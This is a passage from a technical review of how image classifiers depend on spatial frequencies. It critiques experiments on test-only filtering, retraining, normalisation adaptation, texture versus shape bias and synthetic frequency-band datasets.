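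It is unclear what the networks detect in these images. Zeng and colleagues think differences in subject matter are important. When they replaced the pictures with automatically written one-sentence captions, a language model identified the source 63.8% of the time. They also passed the images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image. This might remove traces of file compression or image size, but accuracy fell only to 77.4%.

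*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) disputes this explanation. It repeated the task with the same three collections, and its controlled experiments traced the signal to differences in image resolution rather than subject matter. The two findings are compatible. The captions contain no trace of resolution, so subject matter must predict the source to some extent, but a network given the actual pixels may still rely on resolution, particularly if it is an easier cue. The accuracy on extremely high frequencies fits this view, since such fine patterns are unlikely to reveal much about a picture's subject.

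In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which clinical experts cannot easily do. They measured how often a network scored a randomly chosen patient from a given racial group higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. On unfiltered X-rays from one large collection, a ResNet-34 scored 0.97 for Black patients. Networks trained on high-pass X-rays still performed well when the filter removed a central disc of the spectrum 100 coefficients in diameter, which left no visible anatomy. Banerjee and colleagues were concerned that a medical network could use race without a radiologist noticing. Filtering out one band would not prevent this, because the information is spread across the spectrum.

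### Removing the lowest frequencies from textures

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly contain objects with recognisable shapes. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the class depends more on patterns across the whole image. Their main tasks were classifying colorectal tissue in microscope images (14 classes), fabrics (27 classes) and ground surfaces in photographs from the GTOS dataset (40 classes), and distinguishing real images from AI-generated ones. They used CIFAR-10 for comparison.

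They applied the discrete cosine transform to each whole image and deleted coefficients one diagonal at a time. If $i$ and $j$ are a coefficient's distances from the top-left corner, a diagonal contains all coefficients with the same value of $i+j$. The first diagonal contains one coefficient per colour channel, the second two and the third three, so removing the first $k$ diagonals deletes

$$1+2+\cdots+k=\frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

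coefficients per channel. The researchers trained a new network from scratch at every level, on images with the same diagonals removed as in the test images. In separate runs, they removed diagonals from the middle or from the high-frequency end.

Removing the lowest frequencies raised the accuracy of ResNet-50s on all the texture tasks, by up to 10 points. On the tissue images, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. Removing middle or high frequencies made little difference over most of the range.

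"Higher frequencies" here include almost everything that earlier experiments called low-frequency. For the fabrics, Şirin and colleagues removed 17 diagonals, or 153 of the 50,176 coefficients in each channel, none of them above 8 cycles across the image. The results do not conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls quickly as a high-pass filter becomes more severe, because Şirin and colleagues made a much smaller cut at the very bottom of the spectrum.

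### Average colour and the definition of a shortcut

The paper gives accuracy at each level of filtering for two of the tasks. The table shows this accuracy averaged over six training settings, such as different learning rates. ViT-Small is a small vision transformer.

| Diagonals removed | Coefficients removed per channel | GTOS, ResNet-50 | GTOS, ViT-Small | Tissue, ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
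| 0 | 0 | 69.0% | 57.5% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 76.0% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 75.4% | 60.2% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 10 | 76.8% | 61.1% | 82.1% |
| 8 | 36 | 75.9% | 61.7% | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the first diagonal, which only subtracts the image's average value in each colour channel. On GTOS, this raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 7 points, and removing more diagonals added less than one point.

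The transformer's results on GTOS are less reliable. Under one training setting, its accuracy fell from 59.7% to 34.7% when three diagonals were missing, but rose to 62.5% when seven were missing. Because accuracy varies this much, the best of several filter levels may beat the unfiltered result partly by chance.

Şirin and colleagues say a network has a low-frequency shortcut if its accuracy on otherwise ordinary test images depends disproportionately on a few low frequencies, and if removing low frequencies from both the training and test images improves its accuracy. They include the second condition because a few low frequencies may contain information that the task needs. Networks that classified galaxies and satellite images met only the first condition, because their accuracy fell by about 1 point when the researchers removed low frequencies. Their dependence therefore does not count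 as a shortcut. This definition is stricter than that of a frequency shortcut, which does not require accuracy to improve when the frequencies are removed.

To check the first condition, the researchers kept a trained network fixed, removed one diagonal at a time from the test images and measured the fall in accuracy. On GTOS, the first diagonal accounted for 28%. Only the test images were filtered, so part of the fall may have occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the network, not because it used average colour to identify the class.

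The second condition avoids this problem, but the improvement has more than one possible explanation. Şirin and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple cues, such as shading and camera effects, before complex ones. Earlier theoretical work found that a simple, strongly predictive feature can suppress the learning of other features. Once the simple cue is gone, a network has to learn finer patterns, which predict the class better in new images. Alternatively, differences in lighting may make the task harder, and subtracting the average colour may help simply by making the images more uniform. Training on images with random changes in brightness would help separate these explanations. If it produced the same gain, removing the low frequencies would not be necessary.

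Removing low frequencies improved accuracy in 10 of 12 cases across three texture tasks and four network types. The exceptions were two vision transformers trained on fabrics. The researchers attribute these exceptions to transformers' stronger bias toward low frequencies and to the fabric images, which show people wearing clothes against varied backgrounds.

### Fog and new backgrounds

Şirin and colleagues also tested their networks on images with artificial fog. Even the mildest fog lowered the accuracy of networks trained on unfiltered textures by as much as 70 points. Removing low frequencies from the training and test images recovered up to 40 points. On CIFAR-10, the mildest fog had little effect.

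The recovery is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears, because the researchers filtered the images after adding the fog, so the filter removed much of the fog too. They also tried filtering both before and after adding fog and saw similar trends, but the second filter again removed low-frequency fog. The improvement could therefore come from better features, cleaner images or both. With blur, which mainly affects high frequencies, removing low frequencies helped in some cases and hurt in others.

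NICO++ contains real photographs, without artificial corruption, of 60 categories of object in six settings (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water). The researchers trained ResNet-50s on four settings and tested them on one of the other two. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8 points in one test and 4 in another, and accuracy also rose for seven other combinations of settings. This is good evidence that very low frequencies can make a network less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. It does not establish whether the network had learned to associate particular backgrounds with certain classes, or whether filtering merely made the settings look more alike, for example by removing the difference in brightness between dim and well-lit scenes.

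### Networks trained beforehand

Şirin and colleagues took large networks trained on other images and trained only a final classifier on the filtered images. On GTOS, removing low frequencies raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5 points. DINOv3's accuracy was stable at first and then declined. The accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, fell sharply.

The paper concludes that CLIP depends heavily on low frequencies and cannot recover the lost information from higher ones. But CLIP learned its features from unfiltered images, and training a new final classifier does not change them. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from unfamiliar input as well as missing information. Retraining all of CLIP on filtered images would separate these two causes, but would take far more computation.

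## Why a fall in accuracy may not show which features a network uses

When a network does badly on filtered images, researchers often conclude that it was using the frequencies they removed. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a set of images on which accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% when only the frequencies inside a disc of radius 30 were left, in a spectrum of 224 by 224. The paper concludes that the predictions for these images "rely entirely on high-frequency shortcuts". *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) filters the inputs of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and records the cutoff at which each answer changes. It calls this a reliance test.

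A disc of radius 30 keeps less than 6% of the coefficients, and ordinary networks do badly on most images filtered this severely. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network scored only 29.3% under a similar filter, on photographs that nobody had selected for their fine detail. The drop to 23.7% is therefore weak evidence by itself of which features the network uses. The evidence is stronger because *Natural Jammers* reports that the same filter raised accuracy on another set of images, so the filter does not lower accuracy on all images.

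### Three causes of a fall

Low accuracy under test-only filtering can come from lost information, reliance or disruption.

A network might label a blurred cat as a frog for several reasons. The blur may be so strong that the image no longer contains the information needed to tell cats from frogs. Alternatively, the cat's ears may still be clear enough to identify it, but the network may rely only on details of the fur that the blur removed. Or the network may use the ears, but because the blurred image is unfamiliar, its early layers may respond too weakly to the soft outlines for later layers to identify them correctly.

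Most researchers who filter test images hope to measure how much a network relies on particular features. This reliance can be hard to separate from the disruption caused by filtering, even in principle, because an object's outline is spread across frequency bands. For example, a network that recognises ears only when their edges are sharp uses shape, but it also needs high frequencies to detect that shape.

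### Low-pass images and the crossed design

In their crossed design, Jo and Bengio trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on each of their three versions of CIFAR-10 and on a mixed set of all three. The low-pass filter kept about 37% of the coefficients. The table gives the percentage of test images that the 200-layer networks misclassified.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
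|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 |
| Low-pass | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 |
| Mixed | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 |

Low-pass filtering added 18.15 points to the ordinary network's error. Let $E_{O,L}$ be the error of a network trained on ordinary images and tested on low-pass ones, and so on for the other pairs. Then

$$\underbrace{E_{O,L}-E_{O,O}}_{18.15}=\underbrace{(E_{O,L}-E_{L,L})}_{16.30}+\underbrace{(E_{L,L}-E_{O,O})}_{1.85}.$$

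Low-pass filtering adds 18.15 percentage points of error, and retraining on low-pass images removes 16.30 of them. The retrained network has an error of 7.07% on these images, so missing information can explain at most the remaining 1.85 points. It may explain less, because a better network might make fewer errors on the same images.

The other 16.30 points are a mixture of reliance on features that the filter removes and disruption caused by the filter. Training on low-pass images makes the new network learn features that survive the filter, and also makes it familiar with how filtered images look. An error of 23.37% could have come from a network that recognised animals only by their fur, or from one that used outlines but misread them when they were blurred, and retraining would have fixed either problem.

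The low-pass network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than on low-pass ones, although the ordinary images contained frequencies that were missing from its training images. The same happened with a 92-layer network and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Evidently, unfamiliar content does not always reduce a network's accuracy. Restoring fine detail may do little harm because it mostly sharpens edges that the network already recognises.

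The filter and the task affect how much of the lost accuracy retraining can restore. On SVHN, Jo and Bengio used a much smaller disc, with a radius of 4.25, which keeps about 6% of the coefficients. The 200-layer network's error rose from 1.88% to 8.31%, and retraining reduced it only to 4.90%. Lost information could therefore explain up to 3.02 of the 6.43 added percentage points, almost half.

### Random masks and mixed training

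The random mask deletes each coefficient with a probability of 10%, whether its frequency is high or low. Jo and Bengio drew one mask, with a separate pattern for each colour channel, and applied it to every image. About 1% of the gratings lost both coefficients of their pair and vanished, and 81% lost neither and stayed the same. The other 18% lost one coefficient, which halved their amplitude if the researchers discarded the imaginary part of the result, as is usual.

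Even so, the ordinary network's error more than doubled, from 5.22% to 11.26%. Hardly any of this increase can be due to lost information, because a network trained on randomly filtered images had an error of only 5.90%. The ordinary network is also unlikely to have relied on the removed frequencies, since they were scattered at random and nearly all the others remained. Most of the increase probably comes from disruption, though the mask may have removed a few important low frequencies by chance. Jo and Bengio note that some random masks visibly distort colours.

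The network trained on randomly filtered images had the highest error on low-pass images, 34.19%. If this error measured reliance on high frequencies, random filtering must have greatly increased that reliance, even though it weakens all frequencies equally on average. Random filtering may instead have made the network more sensitive to any change from the frequency pattern of its training images.

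Training on the mixed set nearly closed all the gaps at once. On low-pass images, the mixed network did almost as well as one trained only on those, and its error on ordinary images was 0.15 points above the ordinary network's. Networks of this kind can therefore be accurate on ordinary images without failing on low-pass ones. The mixed network had an advantage, since it trained on three versions of every image and for 120 epochs instead of 100.

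### The surface-statistics interpretation

Jo and Bengio wanted to explain how networks can do well on new photographs yet fail on adversarial examples. They proposed that networks learn "surface statistical regularities" instead of abstract concepts such as what a cat is. Training and test photographs share these regularities, so a network that has learned nothing else will do well on an ordinary test.

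Their argument depends on people still being able to recognise the filtered objects. If a filter changes only the image statistics and leaves the object recognisable, a network that had learned the concept should do about equally well on filtered and unfiltered images. The ordinary network's error rose by 18 points on low-pass images, and going from 92 to 200 layers reduced that rise by only about 2 points. They doubt that mixed training solves the problem, because they think it probably teaches the network only a superficial tolerance of the particular filters used, much as adversarial training protects against some attacks and not others.

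The results show that accuracy depends on the statistics of the training images. They are weaker evidence that the network has not learned shapes or objects, because a disrupted network could fail to recognise a shape it normally uses. The low-pass network also fits the argument poorly, since its error fell when the statistics changed. Jo and Bengio judged recognisability by looking at examples, without measuring how many filtered images people classify correctly. They also say comparing networks with people is unfair, because people see a far wider range of lighting and viewpoints.

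### Networks trained on one part of the spectrum

Wang and colleagues reversed the usual test by training ResNet-18s on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of CIFAR-10 images, rescaled to the normal range of pixel values, and testing them on unfiltered images. A network trained on unfiltered images scored 85.6% on the same test.

| Radius | Low-pass training: accuracy on training images | Low-pass training: accuracy on unfiltered test images | High-pass training: accuracy on training images | High-pass training: accuracy on unfiltered test images |
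|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 71.5% | 97.7% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 97.9% | 75.2% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 77.1% | 93.8% | 12.8% |

A network trained on images high-pass filtered at radius 8 correctly classified 97.7% of its training images but did no better than random guessing on unfiltered test images. The unfiltered images still contain all the high frequencies that the network trained on, so neither lost information nor reliance on a deleted band can explain the failure.

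Disruption is one possible explanation for the fall in accuracy. Under the power law, frequencies within a radius of 8 hold about three quarters of an image's energy, and this network had not been trained on any of them. The rescaling also adds a mismatch. If it gave the high-pass images the same overall contrast as ordinary photographs, it roughly doubled the strength of their fine detail, so in ordinary photographs the network had to detect the same patterns at half the strength, under a large amount of unfamiliar shading.

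The other possible explanation is that the network memorised its training images. A ResNet-18 can memorise CIFAR-10 even with shuffled labels, so high accuracy on the training images does not show that the network learned anything that helps it classify new ones. Testing the network on new high-pass images would distinguish the two explanations, because a network that had memorised its training set would also fail on those, while one that was only disrupted by low frequencies would do well. The published table does not include this test. Yin and colleagues' networks did classify new, severely high-pass filtered ImageNet photographs, so what a network learns from fine detail can generalise, at least with a much larger training set.

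Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies are much more "generalizable" than high ones. This may well be true, but the test favours networks trained on low-pass images, because an unfiltered image resembles its low-pass version far more than its high-pass version. It would be fairer to test each network on new images filtered in the same way as its training set.

The results also depend on how researchers train the networks. Wang and colleagues' network was about 10 points less accurate on unfiltered images when trained on low-pass images at radius 12 than when trained on unfiltered ones. In Jo and Bengio's experiment, which used a slightly stronger filter, the drop was about 1 point.

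### Adding filtered images to the training set

*On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency* (2020) compares ordinary training with training on a mixture of ordinary and filtered images. For every training image, Yedla and Dubey added one copy to which they had applied a randomly chosen high-pass or low-pass Gaussian filter. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and adapted a pretrained ResNet-101 to TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each dataset, they used 36 filtered test sets that differed in the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the Gaussian and the width of the filter in pixels. The table shows accuracy for one severe setting of each filter, with a width of 7 pixels.

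| Test images | Ordinary training | Filtered copies added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unfiltered | 94.95% | 93.94% |
| CIFAR-10, low-pass, $\sigma=1.5$ | 16.14% | 82.91% |
| CIFAR-10, high-pass, $\sigma=1$ | 14.04% | 84.87% |
| TinyImageNet, unfiltered | 71.41% | 70.00% |
| TinyImageNet, low-pass, $\sigma=1.5$ | 25.51% | 49.71% |
| TinyImageNet, high-pass, $\sigma=1$ | 1.42% | 23.73% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's accuracy was close to chance on both kinds of filtered image. The added copies recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on unfiltered images by 1 point. Lost information was therefore a minor cause of the fall in accuracy on this dataset, even under severe filtering.

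The recovery on TinyImageNet was much smaller. Telling 200 classes apart may require information the filters had removed, but some of the remaining fall in accuracy may also come from early layers that could not adjust. Yedla and Dubey kept the first seven layers of the ResNet-101 fixed, so those layers remained adapted to ordinary photographs. The rest of the network had only 20 epochs to adapt.

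One result suggests that the filters changed more than sharpness. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored about 91% on images blurred by a Gaussian with $\sigma=0.5$, which blurs an image about as much as averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. A low-pass filter only 2 pixels wide cannot blur much more than that, yet with $\sigma=1.5$ it reduced accuracy to 25.48%. A change in brightness could explain the low accuracy, for example if the filter's weights did not add up to 1.

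### Correcting the network's internal scale

Researchers can measure disruption more directly by leaving a network's learned weights alone and correcting only its BatchNorm layers. After training, these rescale each internal signal $x$ with a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, estimated from the training images:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Blur, for instance, weakens the signals of edge detectors, so the old values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer fit, and later layers receive inputs on the wrong scale. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recalculated the two values from corrupted images, without labels. Their test set contained ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and fog. A ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, or to 48.6% when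 they recalculated the values from only eight images at a time.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, obtained similar gains from 32 images. A ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 73.9% to 84.3%.

The network's learned weights are identical before and after the correction, and the images contain the same information, so the improvement must come from reducing disruption. The improvement is only a minimum estimate of the disruption, because an unfamiliar image can disrupt a network in other ways than by making the mean and standard deviation wrong. These averages also cover many corruptions that are not frequency filters. Applying the same correction to an ordinary network on low-pass images would give a minimum estimate of how much of Jo and Bengio's 16.30 points is disruption.

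Schneider and colleagues found that the improvement disappeared for large networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Such varied training may already have made their internal signals stable, so the same filter probably disrupts some networks more than others.

### Removing features and retraining

The same problem arises when testing methods that score how important each pixel is to a network's decision. A common test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure the fall in accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argued that accuracy may fall because the deleted pixels were important or because the altered images look unlike the images the network was trained on. The paper proposed deleting the pixels from both training and test images and training a new network, a method called remove and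 retrain.

In one experiment, replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, even though the original network failed on almost all of them.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the network they set out to explain. An experiment they ran on artificial data shows why this matters. Each data point had 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label $y$:

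$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},\qquad y=(z>0).$$

Here $z$ determines the label, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for the 12 uninformative features. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ is strong noise that affects all 16 features together, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is weak noise that differs between them. When the researchers deleted the uninformative features first, the accuracy of a simple linear model fell quickly. When they instead retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy did not fall until they began deleting the informative features.

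When the uninformative features are deleted without retraining, accuracy falls because the original model depended on them, although Hooker and colleagues present this fall as misleading. These features contain the same noise as the informative ones, and a least-squares model uses them to cancel it. Deleting them brings the noise back. After retraining, the model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. Retraining therefore shows that a model can do without the other 12 features, but it doesn't reveal that the original model used them.

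A new network trained on filtered images can switch to whichever frequencies remain, so a fall in accuracy may not show which frequencies the original network used. Şirin and colleagues observed such a change directly when they removed the lowest frequencies from training images of textures. The new networks' accuracy depended on higher frequencies than the original networks' accuracy did, and the dependence was spread more evenly across the spectrum.

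Song, Cha and Seo (2023) go further in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They argue that accuracy after retraining reflects how much information about the label remains in the data, and may not reveal anything about the original network. They deleted half of each bird photograph in a dataset in two ways, neither of which used a network. After retraining, accuracy was 71.0% when they had deleted scattered pixels and 28.2% when they had deleted a single rectangle. Deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels with similar values, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

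Blurring maps of pixel importance before using them to choose which pixels to delete lowered accuracy after retraining in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under this method, lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better map, but blurring a map cannot add information about the network.

### Planting frequencies in another image

Researchers can avoid retraining by adding frequencies to an image as well as removing them. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) studies a classifier that identifies which AI system generated a picture. When images were filtered only at test time, its accuracy held up without low frequencies but collapsed without high ones. Because the filtering could have caused this collapse by disrupting the images, the researchers also combined the high frequencies of a generated image with the low frequencies of a real photograph, a picture from a different generator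 or a plain grey field.

If the classifier then names the donor's generator, the donor's fine detail must be influencing its answer. The paper reports that the effect persisted, though more weakly, when the researchers scrambled this detail, so most of the signal does not depend on how the detail is arranged across the picture. This is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on fine detail than the collapse in accuracy alone, because the network stays the same and the detail changes its answer in a predictable direction. The combined images are still unusual, particularly those with a grey background, so the experiment does not establish how much the classifier relies on fine detail in ordinary pictures.

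### Suppressing texture, shape and colour

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured how much networks rely on different features by weakening one kind at a time while trying to preserve the others. The paper responded to an influential experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, which used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks tended to classify these pictures by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Burgert and colleagues object that a network may prefer one cue when the two conflict without depending on it in normal pictures.

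To disrupt shape, they cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt an object's overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt the shape of its parts. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the images to grey. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 16 broad classes. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and three of the networks kept.

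| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But by their measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 6 by 6 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. This imbalance may explain some of the difference between the columns. The 16-class test was also easy, because the researchers mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, networks kept only 62% of their accuracy on average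 when texture was weakened, still more than the 24% they kept when local shape was disrupted.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54.0% of its original accuracy, compared with 6.9% for full shuffling, so roughly half of the fall could come from the lines. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 91.1% and 34.7%, so the lines could explain much less of the fall. The lines also cover parts of the object, so some of their effect may come from hiding it rather than from adding edges. Still, the same treatment can disrupt one network far more than another, so it is risky to rank how much networks rely on a feature by their falls in accuracy alone.

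### The case for test-only filtering

With test-only filtering, researchers test the network that people use, whereas retraining replaces it with another. Real images are also sometimes blurred by movement, poor focus or dirt on a lens. If a network in a car misreads a blurred road sign, the error matters whether it comes from lost information, reliance or disruption. The fall in accuracy on blurred images can therefore be used to measure the network's robustness without knowing which features it uses.

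This defence works better for low-pass than for high-pass filtering, since cameras rarely produce images with only fine detail. Even for blur, the right fix depends on why accuracy fell. Schneider and colleagues showed that updating the normalisation statistics can reduce disruption without retraining. They argue that standard tests underestimate robustness wherever a system can collect several unlabelled images under the same conditions. If the network relies on fine detail, it needs different training, such as adding filtered copies of the training images. If the blur has removed the information, only a better image will help.

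## Artificial datasets in which the informative frequencies are known

Several frequency bands in a photograph may reveal its class, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Artificial images avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses which frequencies differ between the classes.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, used a very simple version with two classes. Each image $x$ was a faint grating plus noise:

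$$x=\epsilon\,y\,v+w.$$

Here $v$ is the grating, $\epsilon$ is its strength, $y$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and $w$ is random noise in every direction except $v$. The researchers made a separate dataset for each grating that fits a grid of 32 by 32 pixels and trained networks on 10,000 images from each. Each task only requires measuring one grating, so it should be equally easy at every frequency. Nearly all the networks learned their training images almost perfectly, but they classified new images well only at some frequencies. Logistic regression, a much simpler linear method, did better.

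The main cause was pooling, which shrinks the signals inside a network by summarising small neighbourhoods. This makes some frequencies indistinguishable, so noise at one frequency can obscure the signal at another. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, accuracy became similar across frequencies. A network's bias toward certain frequencies can therefore come from its architecture as well as its training images.

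### Four classes with chosen bands

In their 2023 study of frequency shortcuts, Wang and colleagues made four datasets that gave networks a choice of cues. They divided the spectrum of a 32 by 32 image into four even bands, from band 1 (lowest) to band 4 (highest). Each dataset has four classes and a different selected band.

| Class | Bands it contains | Planted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single-band | The selected band only | No |
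| Three-band | The other three | No |
| Patterned | The other three | Yes |
| All-band | All four | No |

Each image contains at least eight frequencies, drawn at random from the bands of its class with probability

$$\Pr(r)=\frac{S}{r+1},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre of the spectrum and $S$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A radius of 1 is eight times as likely as a radius of 15, which roughly imitates the fall in energy in photographs. The planted pattern lies on the diagonal of the spectrum, at the frequencies (1,1), (3,3) and so on up to (15,15). Each band contains two of these eight frequencies, and the researchers removed all eight from the other classes.

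The researchers judged the single-band and patterned classes easy for a person to pick out, and the three-band and all-band classes hard to tell apart.

### The first class a network learns

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tracked its F1 score for each class over the first 500 training steps. A step is one update of the weights, here after 128 images. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the network's answers for a class that are right, with recall $R$, another name for the true positive rate:

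$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A network that gives every image the same label has perfect recall for that class but low precision, so its F1 score is low.

In all four datasets, the single-band class generally had the highest score in the early steps, followed by the patterned class. This was true even when the single band was the one with the highest frequencies. Wang and colleagues also found that three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-9 and VGG-16) learned the single-band class first. They conclude that a network first learns whichever frequencies best separate the classes, whether low or high.

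The experiment shows that a network can learn a class with no low frequencies before it learns the others, but it is weaker evidence that the network used high frequencies to do so. When the selected band is band 4, the other three classes all contain band 1, so a network that detected only coarse detail could recognise the single-band class by the absence of band 1. Removing band 1 from the other classes early in training would help to settle this. If the network then labelled them all as single-band, it must have been relying on the missing coarse detail.

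Networks do not always favour the most informative frequencies, either, as the texture experiments of Şirin and colleagues suggest.

### Success with half the bands

To find out which frequencies the trained networks needed, Wang and colleagues removed two of the four bands from the test images. They reported the results as a relative confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each answer. For images of class $i$ that the network labels as class $j$, the entry is

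$$\Delta_{ij}=100\times\frac{n^{\text{filtered}}_{ij}-n^{\text{original}}_{ij}}{N_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ counts such images and $N_i$ is the number of images in class $i$. If a network recognises 480 of 500 all-band images before filtering and 475 afterwards, the entry for correct answers is $-1$.

The ResNet-18's rate of correct answers for the all-band class fell by 1 percentage point on the dataset with band 1 selected and rose by 1 percentage point on the dataset with band 4 selected. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a frequency shortcut, because the network recognised the class from only part of the spectrum, although the class spans all of it.

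The other three networks gave more mixed results. The table shows the range of changes in their accuracy, in percentage points. Accuracy on the single-band class did not change in any test.

| Selected band | Bands kept | All-band | Three-band | Patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | −2.0 to −0.2 | −0.8 to −0.4 | −7.6 to −1.2 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | −10.8 to −7.0 | −0.6 to +2.2 | −6.6 to −1.2 |
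| 3 | 3 and 4 | −26.4 to −21.0 | −12.8 to +1.8 | −14.0 to −1.8 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | −3.8 to −0.2 | −37.4 to −25.2 | −5.4 to −0.2 |

Every test keeps two bands, including the selected band, which is the only difference between the all-band and three-band classes. Suppose the selected band is band 1 and the filter keeps bands 1 and 4. An all-band image still has frequencies in both, a three-band image only in band 4, and a single-band image only in band 1. As long as each image started with frequencies in all of its bands, these two bands are enough to tell the three classes apart, so bands 2 and 3 are redundant and a network can ignore them.

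A network's success with half the bands therefore shows that the bands carry redundant information. Using half of them is a shortcut only in the loose sense that the network does not use the whole spectrum.

*A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) constructs an even clearer case of redundancy, in which each example joins two images and either one is enough to identify the class. Testing a classifier trained on these examples with joined images from different classes would show which image determines its answer.

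The large falls in the table are also evidence against a general shortcut. With band 3 selected, the share of filtered all-band images that the networks labelled as single-band rose by 26 to 32 points. The sampling favours low frequencies, so some of these images may have had little in band 4 before filtering, and would have looked like single-band images once bands 1 and 2 were removed. With band 4 selected, three-band images kept only band 1. No other class looks like that, yet accuracy on them fell by 25 to 37 points. The networks may have relied on the missing bands, or the unfamiliar images may have disrupted them.

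### Comparing the average spectra of classes

In photographs, nobody has planted the differences between classes, so Wang and colleagues devised a measure to find them. They call it the Accumulative Difference of Class-wise average Spectrum (ADCS). For each class $c$, they average the magnitude of every coefficient over the images of that class, which gives $E_c(u,v)$. They then compare the class with every other class $d$:

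$$\text{ADCS}_c(u,v)=\sum_{d\neq c}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(E_c(u,v)-E_d(u,v)\bigr).$$

The sign is $+1$ if class $c$ has the larger average, $-1$ if it has the smaller one, and 0 if the averages are equal. If three classes have averages of 5, 3 and 2 at some frequency, the first scores $1+1=2$, the second scores $1-1=0$, and the third scores $-1-1=-2$. Averages of 5, 4.9 and 4.8 would give the same scores, because the size of the differences doesn't affect the measure. Neither does phase or how much the images within a class vary.

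Wang and colleagues applied the measure to ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet on which scores run from $-9$ to $+9$. Zebras had unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies. Hummingbirds had less energy than most classes at almost all frequencies, although one sentence in the supplement describes their energy at many high frequencies as high.

The researchers then tested a ResNet-18 on low-pass and high-pass images during its first 1,200 training steps. Precision was generally highest for zebras, and recall was generally highest for hummingbirds. The researchers conclude that the network learned these two classes faster than the rest. Two other networks also generally did better on these classes.

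A network could have high recall for hummingbirds even if it had learned little about them beyond an association with low energy. Filtering removes energy from every image, so such a network may label filtered images of many classes as hummingbirds. The researchers say that ADCS describes how classes differ and should not be used directly to predict which one a network will learn first.

### Changing energy and usefulness separately

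A network may rely on high-energy frequencies either because of their energy or because they predict the class. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang altered CIFAR-10 photographs to try to separate these causes.

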